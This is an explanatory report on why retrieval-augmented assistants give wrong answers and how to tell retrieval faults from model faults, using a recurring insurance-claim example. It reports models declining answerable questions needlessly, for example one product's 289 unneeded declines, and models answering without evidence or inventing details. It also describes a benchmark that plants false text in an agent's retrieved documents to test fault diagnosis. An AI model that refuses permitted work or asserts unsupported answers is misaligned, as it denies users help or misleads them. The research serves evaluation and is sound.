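CustomGPT.ai's caution also led its product to decline 289 times on questions whose answers were in the collection. The published rates imply fewer than 60 such cases for OpenAI's product, which did about as well on the canaries. Most of CustomGPT.ai's extra declining therefore brought no measurable protection against unsupported answers. In 258 of the 289 cases, its retriever had returned no citations, so the product seems to decline mainly when the search finds nothing. That approach doesn't work with plain vector search, which always returns something. The Gemini product reported retrieved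 chunks on practically every question and answered practically every question.

Outside the canaries, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers, 98% of which cited documents, and the Gemini product gave 70, all with retrieved chunks attached. OpenAI's product doesn't provide comparable data. The Gemini product attached chunks to almost all its answers, so its 100% isn't specific to errors, and an officer can't use the presence of a source to tell a wrong answer from a right one. The typical error, do Rosario and colleagues conclude, begins with retrieved text that doesn't settle the question, which the model then treats as if it did.

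### When the model can search for itself

A search agent could in principle handle missing evidence better, because it can search again before it answers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, tested whether access to search affects a model's ability to decline to answer. The test used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or omit essential information, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. The answerable questions are similar to these and of similar length.

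Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correctly declining unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's results section reports this 7-percentage-point drop as 12.8%, which is the relative change. Much of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, though Kimi-K2 improved slightly. For most models, then, search had a modest effect on declining, and the bigger problem was that they answered almost half of the unanswerable questions even without it.

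The effect can build up over repeated searches. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini run up to 19 searches per question, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, but it kept getting worse at declining unanswerable ones. In a separate test of conversation history, GPT-4o-mini declined an unanswerable question less often after a series of answerable ones, and the effect grew with the length of the conversation. After a series of unanswerable questions, its rate of correct declining held steady or improved a little. An officer who has had eight good answers in a row may therefore be more likely to get an unsupported ninth, though the researchers reported the conversation test for only one older model.

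The type of document retrieved seems to matter more than the amount of searching. The researchers grouped the unanswerable questions by what the search had returned. When every relevant document appeared to support an answer, six models declined to answer only 16% to 20% of the time. When every one indicated that the question had no answer, they declined 89% to 99% of the time. Because the groups depended on what the search happened to return, the questions in the second may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. The researchers then added ten artificial documents per question that pointed out the problem. The models correctly declined only 3.6 points more often on average, perhaps because the retriever ranked the new documents low or because ordinary documents outnumbered them.

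The researchers chose these questions because none has an answer that a retriever could miss, which isolates the model's decision from faults in retrieval. The geyser question, by contrast, has a definite answer in a document that the search failed to return. The results show that models with search tend to answer when they should decline, but not how often this happens after a retrieval miss.

Some vendors now address the problem with repeated searches. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that breaks up complex business questions and keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers. More searches would recover an exclusion clause that the first one missed. But if the clause isn't in the collection, the over-searching results suggest that more searches could make an unsupported answer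 more likely, unless the check for sufficient context works well.

### How a model comes to answer or decline

Models answer without evidence partly because training and tests reward guessing. Researchers have also looked for the mechanism inside the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. These components add their output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

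Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied these scores just before the model starts to write. They took the highest logit among the tokens that could begin an answer, such as "Yes" or "According", and subtracted the highest logit among the tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as the first word of "Insufficient evidence":

Δ(x) = z_answer(x) − z_decline(x)

A positive margin Δ means that the model's best answering token is more likely than its best declining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as likely as the declining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models answered or declined in 97.6% of cases.

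They measured the margin in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of 1,000 questions. One set, based on MuSiQue, is close to a retrieval miss because its designers removed a document needed for the answer. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.811, where 0.5 is chance. The models therefore carried some information about whether a question was answerable. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which means a model would tend to answer them.

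Because the components add their outputs together, Nguyen and colleagues could divide the margin into a contribution vₖ from each one, plus a constant κ:

Δ(x) = κ + Σ vₖ(x)

For example, if the early layers contribute +6, the later ones contribute −3, and the constant is zero, the margin is +3 and the model answers despite the late correction. The researchers found roughly this pattern. To locate the components responsible, they gave each one a gate, a setting between off and fully on, and adjusted all the gates together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to close every gate and, in a separate run, to open every gate. They call the components whose gates resisted the commit-abstain circuit. The circuit includes a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Those that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers than those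 that promote declining.

Interventions show that these components influence the decision to answer or decline. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the declining components by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect on both. The interventions made models more or less cautious overall, but no better at telling which questions they should decline.

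Switching off the answering components made models answer more often, with 31.7% of decisions flipping from declining to answering and 3.4% flipping the other way. This is the opposite of what the components' label would lead us to expect. The AUROC of the margin also dropped by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 when the researchers removed the same number of random components. Their explanation is that the answering components also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so removing them destroys the distinction. That is plausible, but it means that "answering" and "declining" only loosely describe what the two groups of components do.

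The claim that the correction arrives too late and too weak is based largely on observation. The researchers recorded how the margin built up from layer to layer, but none of their interventions changed the order in which the signals arise. When they amplified the components that favor declining to answer, by as much as a thousandfold, models still answered some unanswerable questions. Amplification that large outweighs nearly everything else in the running total, so the result is weak evidence about normal operation. They repeated the search for a circuit in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Whether commercial models work the same way is unknown.

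In a second project, *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced how retrieved text influences the answers of Llama 3 8B. For each answer, they built a graph whose edges show how strongly a token at one layer contributes to a token at a later one. They compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of three question sets. Influence travelled along longer paths and spread over more tokens in correct answers than in wrong ones, where a few tokens dominated. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same contrast.

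Guo and colleagues then looked at 667 questions whose contexts were designed to mix supporting and distracting passages. In the model's early layers, the words of the question influenced one another more when the model answered correctly, while wrong answers came with stronger direct links from the question to wording in the retrieved text that ended up in the answer. They interpret this as a shortcut, in which the model picks up text that resembles the question before it has worked out what the question requires. If they are right, the model can repeat the retriever's mistake and use the flood clause because that clause is also about water damage.

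So far this is only a correlation, because a hard question could produce both an unusual graph and a wrong answer without one causing the other. To test their explanation, Guo and colleagues changed the model's attention while it was running. In the early layers, they increased attention among the question's words by half and halved attention to the retrieved text. In the later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer in progress. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667.

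The gain shows that the allocation of attention affects accuracy in this model. The researchers made all three changes together and compared the result only with the unmodified model, so it's unclear which changes helped. Some other adjustment to attention might have worked as well. The modified model still got 38% of the questions wrong, so the shortcut they describe may explain only some of the errors.

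### Errors with the evidence in the context

Leung and colleagues traced 377 wrong answers by hand and attributed 93 to the language model itself, after the earlier steps had worked. The system sometimes mixed up the facts of separate cases. When asked what sentences two defendants, Q. Ruiz and M. Ward, had received, it correctly gave Ward's four years and then added that Ruiz had the right to appeal within 30 days. Leung and colleagues think the model treated facts about the two defendants as related and combined them. The reply mentions both people and reads as complete, so a user could easily miss that it omits Ruiz's sentence, which was five years.

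Other errors came from misusing the text. One company had reduced its liabilities by $30 million, but the model added two numbers from the context and gave $50 million. In another case, it placed a December change of directors before one in October. Asked for the facts of M. Harris's crimes, it gave the verdict and the life sentence but left out that she had tampered with her business partner's brakes. That reply was accurate and faithful to the documents, so it would probably pass a faithfulness check, but it didn't answer the question.

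The model also invented a history of Parkinson's disease, with tremors and postural instability, for a patient named K. Mendoza. The retrieved text contained no such history. According to the hospital record, the patient had been generally healthy before the current symptoms began.

Results from an automatic classifier built by Leung and colleagues suggest that misreading is much more common than invention. The classifier attributed 272 of 832 errors to the language model, and labelled 178 of these as misinterpretation and 34 as fabrication. It agreed with human labels on the type of error only 40.3% of the time, so these counts are rough. The changes to chunking and retrieval described earlier cut the total number of errors, but those attributed to the language model rose slightly to 288. Better retrieval did not improve how the model read the evidence, and some questions that had previously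 failed for lack of evidence may now have failed at this later step.

A model can also rely on parametric knowledge and disregard the document. Leung and colleagues give an example, though the documents in that case didn't permit an answer. Asked for a company's total liabilities, the system combined several figures from the context using a general idea of accounting and answered $85 million. The classifier found only four errors of this kind. The documents concerned particular companies, court cases and patients about which the model could have learned little in training, so parametric knowledge had few chances to interfere.

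When a retrieved document conflicts with what a model has memorized, the model often follows the document. In the medical test described earlier, a single outdated document led GPT-5.5 to change most of the answers it had got right from memory. For an insurer, an assistant that relies on last year's policy is probably a bigger concern than one that ignores the current policy.

Joren and colleagues tested large models from 2024 on hand-labelled pairs of questions and contexts. On the 63 questions with sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 9 wrong, GPT-4o 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2. Across their tests, some errors made with sufficient context were counted as errors only because the answer key contradicted the source. In others the model failed to combine facts from different passages or to do the arithmetic, and in many cases the researchers couldn't determine the cause. Missing evidence affected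 some models much more than others. Claude's error rate was 3.2% with sufficient context and 36.5% without it, while GPT-4o's rose only from 12.7% to 15.4%.

Claude had a low error rate but declined more questions needlessly. It declined 7 of the 63 questions that the context could answer, compared with 3 for GPT-4o and 1 for Gemini. The test of commercial products showed the same trade-off. About 11% of the CustomGPT.ai product's declines outside the canaries came with citations, so it had found something, though not necessarily text that contained the answer. In pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues checked the retrieved chunks. In a third of that product's failures, the chunks contained the answer but the system had declined or answered wrongly.

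### Small models

The most pessimistic results about how models use the evidence they are given concern small models, which people use when documents must stay on a phone or laptop or when larger models cost too much. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. For 756 questions, Pandey gave the four smallest models retrieved text that began with a Wikipedia passage containing the expected answer (oracle context). Pandey had first asked each model the questions without documents, so the results distinguish what a model already knew from what it had to read.

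The best of these four, Qwen2.5 7B, gave the expected answer to only 14.6% of the questions that it couldn't answer alone. It also lost 41.6% of the answers that it had got right without documents. Since it had known 18.5% of the answers to begin with, the overall gain from oracle context was small:

0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 ≈ 4.2 percentage points

With ordinary retrieval instead of oracle context, the net effect was a loss of about 3 points. This is not surprising, because the test collection covered only 2% of Wikipedia, so the retriever's top five passages included one with the answer for about 16% of questions.

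Pandey's automatic sorting classed 61% of Qwen2.5 7B's failures with oracle context as answers with no meaningful connection to the passage, and another 24% as needless refusals. The 3-billion-parameter version refused less often, but when asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, it replied that it couldn't determine this from a context that named Andrew Lloyd Webber. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, it wrongly answered Liam Neeson, an actor in the film whose name appeared in the passage. Telling the model to use the context only if it helped made almost no difference. On a smaller set of 200 questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% when told to answer from the context, and 19.5% with no documents.

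Several features of the test make the models look worse than they are. A passage can contain the right words without answering the question, and HotpotQA questions may need facts from a second passage, so Pandey's oracle context isn't always sufficient context. Grading required an exact match, so a reply that the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889 got no credit because the expected answer was "1889". Counting such replies as correct would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The same rule probably exaggerates the loss of known answers, since a model that reads a passage may give a longer reply than one that answers from memory. The four models also ran in a compressed 4-bit form, although an uncompressed 8-billion-parameter Llama still scored lower with ordinary retrieval than without documents.

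Joren and colleagues got a different result with Mistral 7B, a model of about the same size. Retrieved text raised its share of correct answers from 32% to 46.6% on HotpotQA and from 6.6% to 28.8% on MuSiQue, with a language model grading the replies by meaning. Small models can therefore benefit from retrieval, at least when the retriever finds useful text and the grader accepts differently worded answers. But with retrieved text, Mistral 7B still answered 44.2% of the HotpotQA questions and 59.4% of the MuSiQue questions incorrectly, and it declined only about one in ten.

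We can infer little about large models from Pandey's figures. GPT-4o and its contemporaries answered more than 80% of the hand-labelled questions correctly when the context was sufficient, and the commercial products of 2026 were right at least 97% of the time when they answered short factual questions. Pandey expects that models need more than 7 billion parameters to use context reliably. An insurer that runs its assistant on a large hosted model can expect it to find a plainly worded exclusion in the context most of the time. If the insurer instead puts a 3-billion-parameter model on its assessors' tablets to save money, it can't assume that a retrieved exclusion will change the answer.

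## How to tell whether retrieval or the model is at fault

Suppose an insurer's assistant tells a claims officer that a policy covers a burst geyser, and a colleague later finds the exclusion. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the insurer should find out where the answer went wrong before changing the system, because different people repair the search and the model, using different tools. A new prompt can't recover a clause that the reranker dropped, nor can a better index help if the model had the clause and contradicted it. The wrong answer may look identical in both cases, so the team needs a record of the exchange. In their example, performance monitoring shows that the request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens, but not whether the exclusion clause was in the context.

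### Checking one wrong answer

When an assistant's reply doesn't match the reference answer, someone should first check the reference answer against the source document, because answer keys contain mistakes and the graders that apply them make mistakes too. Leung and colleagues read 406 answers that a language model had marked wrong and found that 29 of them, about 7%, weren't errors. In GeopoliticalQA, a set of questions about intelligence reports, GPT-5.4 rated 8% of the reference answers as unfaithful to their own sources. Shared names are one cause of faulty reference answers. Joren and colleagues describe cases in which the reference answer concerns one person and the context describes another with the same name. The scoring software can also be at fault. Do Rosario and colleagues found five defects in theirs before the main test, one of which would have counted every "I don't know"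 as a wrong answer.

The next step is to check whether the collection contains the answer. This means reading the original documents or running a plain text search on them, because the assistant's own retriever would repeat any mistake it made the first time. If the answer isn't there, no change to the search will help. If it is, the next check is whether the passage also appears in the indexed chunks, since indexing can lose text.

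Searching retrieved text only for the answer's wording can make a failed retrieval look successful. Because short answers such as "South" or "5,000" can appear in many unrelated chunks, Muthyam counted a retrieval as successful only if a chunk came from the right source paragraph. A later check searched the text sent to the model for the answer's wording. In one run with deliberately corrupted retrieval, the wording appeared in 60.8% of contexts, although the retriever had found the right paragraph for only 59.2% of questions, so some of the matches must have come from unrelated text.

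The next step is to trace the passage through the logs, from the chunks the retriever returned to the reranked order and the final context, to find where it disappeared. If an access filter removed it, the system worked as intended, and the officer needs permission to see the document or a colleague who already has access.

The last step is to compare each claim in the answer with the context, ignoring anything you know from elsewhere. This is faster if the model has to cite line numbers for its evidence, as in a test from *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026). One question asks which character in a long text cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. Line 1,284 mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. A model that answers "Stuart" but cites a different line gets credit for the answer but not the evidence, which exposes lucky guesses. However, the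 line numbers are not a complete record of what the model used, because models often cited only part of the evidence when an answer depended on two separate facts.

### Rerunning the question

These checks show what evidence the model had, but not whether different evidence would have changed its answer. You can test that by asking the question again, once with oracle context (passages known to contain the answer) and once with no documents. Each run needs a few repeats because a model's answer to the same question can vary.

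| With oracle context | With no documents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model needed evidence that it didn't get or couldn't pick out |
| Right | Right | The model knew the answer, and the retrieved text misled it |
| Wrong | Right | The model misread the document, or the document contradicts the reference answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model can't use the evidence, or the chosen passages are incomplete |

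Oracle context both adds the missing passage and removes the irrelevant ones. A developer can separate these effects by keeping the original context and either adding only the missing chunk or removing only a suspect one. *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a developer do this by selecting and deselecting chunks and generating the answer again. If removing one chunk makes a wrong answer right, that is direct evidence that the chunk contributed to the error.

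A wrong result with oracle context should be checked before anyone replaces the model. In Pandey's test of small models, 7% to 8% of such failures involved only the form of the reply. Others were refusals, which need a different fix from misreadings.

### Context recall and faithfulness

A team with hundreds of wrong answers needs numbers it can compute for each one. Let E be the set of pieces of evidence that a question needs, C the context, and A the set of separate claims in the answer. Then:

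context recall = |E ∩ C| / |E|

faithfulness = (number of claims in A that C supports) / |A|

The geyser question needs two pieces of evidence, the clause that covers escaping water and the exclusion for gradual deterioration. If only the first reaches the context, context recall is 1/2. Suppose the assistant then says that the policy covers water escaping from a heating appliance and that the appliance's age makes no difference. The context supports only the first statement, so faithfulness is also 1/2. If the assistant had made only that statement, faithfulness would have been 1, but the officer would still have approved a claim that the policy excludes.

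In an October 2026 book preprint, Darapaneni and colleagues base a decision rule on these two scores. If context recall is low, they label the error a retrieval failure, regardless of faithfulness. If recall is adequate but faithfulness is low, they label it a generation failure, meaning that the fault lies with the language model or its prompt. If both are adequate, they assume that the reference answer or the judge is wrong and pass the case to a person.

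In a test on 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a planted cause, the rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation and left 34 undetermined. It agreed with the planted cause 91% of the time. If the undetermined cases count as misses, it assigned the wrong cause to only about 20 answers. This shows the rule works when its scores are accurate and each error has one cause. On live questions, a judge model has to estimate both scores, so its mistakes carry over to the labels.

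The last branch of the rule also needs to cover two more cases. An answer can have high scores on both measures and still be wrong because the document is out of date. It can also be accurate but fail to answer the question, like the reply that gave M. Harris's life sentence when the question was about the facts of the crime. A person who expects a faulty reference answer may overlook both problems.

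### When both parts fail

Suppose only the flood clause reaches the context, and the assistant answers that the policy covers the geyser. The retriever failed to deliver the evidence, and the model answered even though a clause about floods doesn't settle the question. The decision rule counts this as a retrieval failure, so only the search team hears about it. If the team improves the search, the assistant will answer this question correctly, but the model will make up another answer the next time a passage is missing.

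In another case, retrieval returns the cover clause without its exclusion, and the assistant reports the clause accurately. Nothing in the context shows that anything is missing, so it would be unfair to expect the model to decline, and fixing retrieval is enough. The two cases have the same low context recall but differ in faithfulness, so the rule should take both measures into account.

| | The answer follows from the context | The answer doesn't follow from the context |
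|---|---|---|
| **All the evidence is in the context** | Check the document's date, the reference answer and whether the reply addresses the question | Repair the model or its prompt |
| **Evidence is missing** | Repair retrieval or the collection | Repair retrieval or the collection, and make the model decline when evidence is missing |

Single labels cause the same problem in the taxonomy by Leung and colleagues, which sorts errors by the earliest step that went wrong. In three of their examples, described earlier, the documents don't contain the answer: the cleaning company's financial safeguards, the retailer's stock exchange and the money that Green Fields raised. The system answered all three questions when it should have declined. Yet the taxonomy lists the cleaning company under chunking, the retailer under reranking and only Green Fields under generation. Leung and colleagues acknowledge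 that errors often occur together. A developer who looked only at the totals per step would see one error each in chunking, reranking and generation, and could miss that the model had answered without evidence every time.

### How reliable the automatic labels are

The sufficient-context rater by Joren and colleagues, which uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, is the most accurate of the instruments checked against human labels. It agreed with people on 93% of 115 hard cases, making eight errors, four in each direction. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 87% and 96%. Without a worked example in its instructions, the rater agreed with people on 87% of the cases.

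A smaller rater, with 24 billion parameters, reached 88%. It reads the context in pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole if any one piece is sufficient, so it can miss an answer that depends on two distant passages. An entailment model that also received the reference answer was right 94% of the time when it called a context sufficient, but it recognised only 73% of the sufficient contexts, which would make retrieval look worse than it is. Gemini can make the opposite error and rate an insufficient context as sufficient, as with the cover clause retrieved without its exclusion.

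RAGExplorer runs a series of checks to assign each wrong answer one main cause. It first checks whether the documents lack the answer, then whether the reply is in the wrong format. Next it looks for the needed evidence among the chunks that the reranker considered, then in the final context. If fewer than 70% of the evidence sentences are present at either point, it labels the error as evidence missing at that point. If the context holds all the evidence, it labels the error as a failure to extract the answer. A language model sorts the remaining errors into incomplete answers, answers at the wrong level of detail and unclear cases.

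Tian, Feng and colleagues chose a 70% threshold because systems often answered correctly from partial evidence. The test questions come from MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles that lists two to four facts for each answerable question. If each fact is one sentence, the 70% threshold has the same effect as requiring every fact when a question has two or three, since one missing fact leaves 50% or 67%. When a question has four facts, retrieving three makes 75% and passes. The language model then sorts the answer using the question, the reference answer and the system's reply, but not the retrieved chunks, so it can label an answer "incomplete" when the real cause was that the fourth fact was missing from the context.

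RAGExplorer's evaluation used two case studies and interviews with four experts, which test whether the software is useful, not whether its labels are right. One case study shows why labels help. A developer compared overlapping and non-overlapping document chunks and found nearly the same accuracy. The labels showed that without overlap, the search found more of the evidence, but the ranking then left more of it out of the final context. The developer's next step was to add a reranker, which the accuracy figures alone wouldn't have suggested.

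Leung and colleagues' classifier traces each error backwards through the system. If enough of the needed chunks reached the language model, it attributes the error to the model. If the reranker dropped them, it attributes the error to reranking. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the question's key concepts appear in the chunks that should have answered it, to distinguish bad chunking from a failed search. The classifier named the same step as the human annotators for 218 of 377 errors (57.8%).

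| Step at fault, according to people | Errors | Classifier named the same step | Classifier named the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 77 | 49 | 10 |
| Retrieval | 161 | 85 | 40 |
| Reranking | 46 | 22 | 10 |
| Language model | 93 | 62 | 62 |

The classifier attributed 122 errors to the language model, and people agreed on only 62 of them. When the choice was simply between the language model and an earlier step, it matched people on 286 errors, or 76%. Attributing every error to an earlier step would have matched them on 284. The labels still carry some information, because the classifier blamed the language model for 67% of the errors that people attributed to it and 21% of the others. But a team that relied on the classifier's totals would spend too much effort on the model. This bias may be partly due to the classifier checking the latest step first, whereas people looked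 for the earliest fault.

Agreement between repeated runs cannot replace this kind of check. The classifier labelled the detailed type of each error ten times and gave the same label every time for 388 of 832 errors, but its agreement with people on error type was only 40.3%.

A judge that doesn't see the retrieved text can't tell whether retrieval or the model is at fault. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) tested RAG systems on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the finance ministry. A GPT-4o judge attributed about 72% of GPT-4o's errors to misinterpretation of the law and about 27% to retrieval. But for 52% to 56% of all questions, the search's top 200 results included none of the provisions that the ministry's experts had cited, and the model received only 20 results.

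One of these percentages is a share of errors and the other is a share of all questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The judge's prompt explains much of the mismatch. It contained the question and the two answers to compare, and it defined a retrieval error as an answer that relies on the wrong law. If the search missed the right law and the model recalled the law but misapplied it, the judge would have recorded a misinterpretation. These labels therefore can't support Kim and Lee's inference that better retrieval alone wouldn't address the main source of GPT-4o's errors.

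Canary questions avoid the problem of attribution because their answers are absent from the collection. The retriever has nothing to miss, so any answer shows that the model failed to decline. Canaries are also easy to write. An insurer could ask about policies it has never sold, which no model could answer from memory. It would need many canaries, though. Do Rosario and colleagues had 18, and a system that declines all 18 could still answer up to about 15% of such questions, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 canaries, all declined.

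### Scoring retrieval and reading separately

A team can also test the retriever and the model separately before anything goes wrong. Solopova and colleagues did this for GeopoliticalQA in October 2026. They scored search systems on whether the top ten results contained the chunks cited in the reference answer, which cites 1.55 chunks on average. To measure how well models read without search errors affecting the score, they gave each model the retrieved text behind the reference answer and had GPT-5.4 grade the replies from 1 to 3. The figures below are for the systems they picked as best at each task, BM25 keyword search and Llama 3.3 70B.

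| Type of question | Share of cited chunks retrieved | Answers with flaws, given the right text |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 89% | 28% |
| Comparative | 88% | 38% |
| Inferential | 82% | 47% |
| About risks | 78% | 70% |

Solopova and colleagues conclude that writing the answer is the main difficulty. Separating retrieval from writing is sound, but their figures can overstate the difficulty of writing. "Flawed" covers everything below the top grade, including minor faults. Counting only the lowest grade, unsupported claims affected 9% of all answers, missing or incorrect content 7%, and needless refusals 2%. The 70% figure for questions about risks comes from only about ten questions, if the sample of 250 kept the proportions of the full set as intended.

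The search also had an easier test, because the chunks counted as needed had all been found by a hybrid search, with BM25 as one half, when the reference answers were written. Any evidence that search missed couldn't have entered the answer key. Human graders also agreed only modestly on what counts as a good answer, with an average kappa of 0.24 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

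Banerjee and colleagues used a similar design but came to the opposite conclusion, that retrieval held the system back. They ran 50 questions from MultiHop-RAG under two conditions. In one, the model received every article it needed, mixed with 20 others, about 241,000 characters in all. In the other, a retriever had to find the evidence among 6,296 chunks from 609 articles. They blamed retrieval because the search found at least one needed chunk far more often than it found all of them. The comparison isn't quite even, since the retriever searched all 609 articles and the long context held only a few dozen. It shows the effect of imperfect search but can't establish which method is better.

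The number of facts per question probably explains much of the disagreement. If each needed passage reaches the context 85% of the time, independently of the others, a question that needs four passages has all of its evidence only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). An insurer whose questions usually depend on a cover clause and several exclusions should expect retrieval to matter more than it did for GeopoliticalQA.

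### Unclear evidence and closed systems

Context recall is reliable only if the list of needed evidence is complete. If the exclusion appears in both the policy wording and a customer leaflet, but the list names only the policy, a retriever that finds the leaflet scores zero despite finding valid evidence. Solopova and colleagues gave credit for exact copies of a listed chunk but counted reworded copies as misses. The Korean study had the same weakness because it counted only the laws that the experts had cited. A sufficiency rater doesn't need a list, so it is a useful cross-check. When recall is low but the rater rates the context as sufficient, a person should look for a second valid source before recording a retrieval failure.

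The formula also weights all evidence equally. If a question needs ten clauses and only the exclusion is missing, context recall is 0.9, which would pass most thresholds, but the answer is wrong. For policies and contracts, it is safer to mark the clauses that can reverse the answer and count the evidence as missing if any of them is absent.

Some products don't reveal what they retrieved. This limited do Rosario and colleagues, who could attribute failures only where the product returned its citations or retrieved chunks. Even a list of citations may leave out text that the model read. A customer of such a product can still run rough versions of the tests. Pasting the exclusion clause into the question imitates oracle context. Asking again in the clause's own words, or uploading that one policy to an otherwise empty collection, makes the search much easier. If the answer is then right, the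 search was probably at fault, though the customer can't tell which step of it failed.

### A batch of 100 wrong answers

Suppose the insurer collects 100 answers that its grader marked wrong and reviews them by hand. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Result of the checks | Answers | Right when rerun with oracle context |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was right and the reference or the grader was wrong | 8 | not run |
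| The collection never held the answer | 9 | not run |
| The collection held only an outdated policy | 5 | not run |
| Indexing lost the passage | 6 | 5 |
| The retriever missed the passage | 34 | 26 |
| The reranker dropped the passage | 10 | 8 |
| The evidence was in the context | 28 | 9 |

Evidence was missing for 59 answers, including nine whose evidence was never in the collection and excluding the outdated policies. The two-score rule would classify all 59 as retrieval failures. When the team reads the answers against their contexts, it finds that 24 follow from text that looked complete and 35 contain claims that the context didn't support. In those 35, the model also failed to decline. It repeats 20 of them when asked again without documents, which suggests that they came from its training. The other 15 probably came from passages on related topics.

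Of the 28 wrong answers that had the evidence in the context, nine became correct when rerun with oracle context, which only removed irrelevant chunks. Better reranking might fix those nine, along with the eight that oracle context corrected after the reranker had dropped their passage, for a total of 17. The other 19 of the 28 stayed wrong with oracle context, so they need a different prompt or model, but the reruns can't show whether either would work.

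The insurer should try repairing the retriever first, because that could correct up to 26 wrong answers, more than any other single repair. An instruction to decline more readily would affect 35 answers, but it would turn them into "I don't know", even though the collection holds the answer for most of them. The retriever's lead over the other repairs is uncertain, since its share in another batch of 100 could easily be 26 or 43 instead of 34. But a new search method is easy to test, because the team can run the 34 questions through it without generating answers and count how many of the missing passages it finds. The team should also test it on questions the assistant already answers correctly, in case it loses passages that the old method found.

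## Finding the fault when an assistant searches in several steps

When an assistant searches once, the log holds one query and one set of chunks to check. A search agent writes each new query after reading the earlier results, so a mistake in the first search changes what it looks for next. Suppose the claims officer asks which exclusions applied to a policy on the day a geyser burst. The agent must first find out which edition of the policy was in force. If that search returns last year's edition, the agent searches for last year's exclusions, finds them and reports them accurately. Anyone who inspects only the last search will miss the mistake, because its query, document and answer are consistent with each other.

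Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a question whose answer was the mountain bluebird of Idaho. The clues included the height of the state's capitol and the state's border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the state could be foreign. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the other clues to fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked candidate states one by one and got the right answer. It made 37 searches and GLM made 38, so the number of searches did not indicate which answer was wrong.

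A later search can also repair an earlier mistake. The log then contains a bad search that did no harm, and a developer who looks for anything suspicious may blame that search for an unrelated error.

### A three-step example

*When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) traces a question that takes three searches to answer. The question is who is president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. Without interference, the agent's answer matched the dataset's answer key, which predates a change of president.

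| Step | What the agent searched for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satyo Husodo's country of birth | Indonesia |
| 2 | The commission's other founding country | East Timor |
| 3 | The president of East Timor | Francisco Guterres |

The researchers then replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the text retrieved at step two and let the agent continue. It finally answered that the president's name was not provided. A user would take this for a sensible "I don't know", and a developer would probably look for a missing document about presidents. Searching the agent's later queries for the planted name would not have revealed the fault either, because the name never appeared in them.

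Of five diagnostic methods applied to the run, only one correctly identified step two as the source of the fault. It worked by repairing each step in turn to see whether the answer changed. A judge model picked step three, two other methods picked step one, and a simple rule picked the writing of the answer.

### Planting a fault and asking where it is

This example comes from AgenticRAG-FP, a benchmark that Pothuru and colleagues published in August 2026. In their main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on three-step questions from MuSiQue that it had already answered correctly. At a chosen step, the researchers removed the retrieved text, replaced it with irrelevant documents, or added a false or outdated claim. The agent then continued, writing its own later queries. If the final answer was wrong, each diagnostic method was tested on whether it identified the step with the planted fault. The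 figures below are the shares of failed runs in which each method identified the correct step.

| Method | Fault at step 1 (43 runs) | Fault at step 2 (36 runs) | Fault at step 3 (21 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the answer | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Judge model | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Repair test | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Always naming step 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

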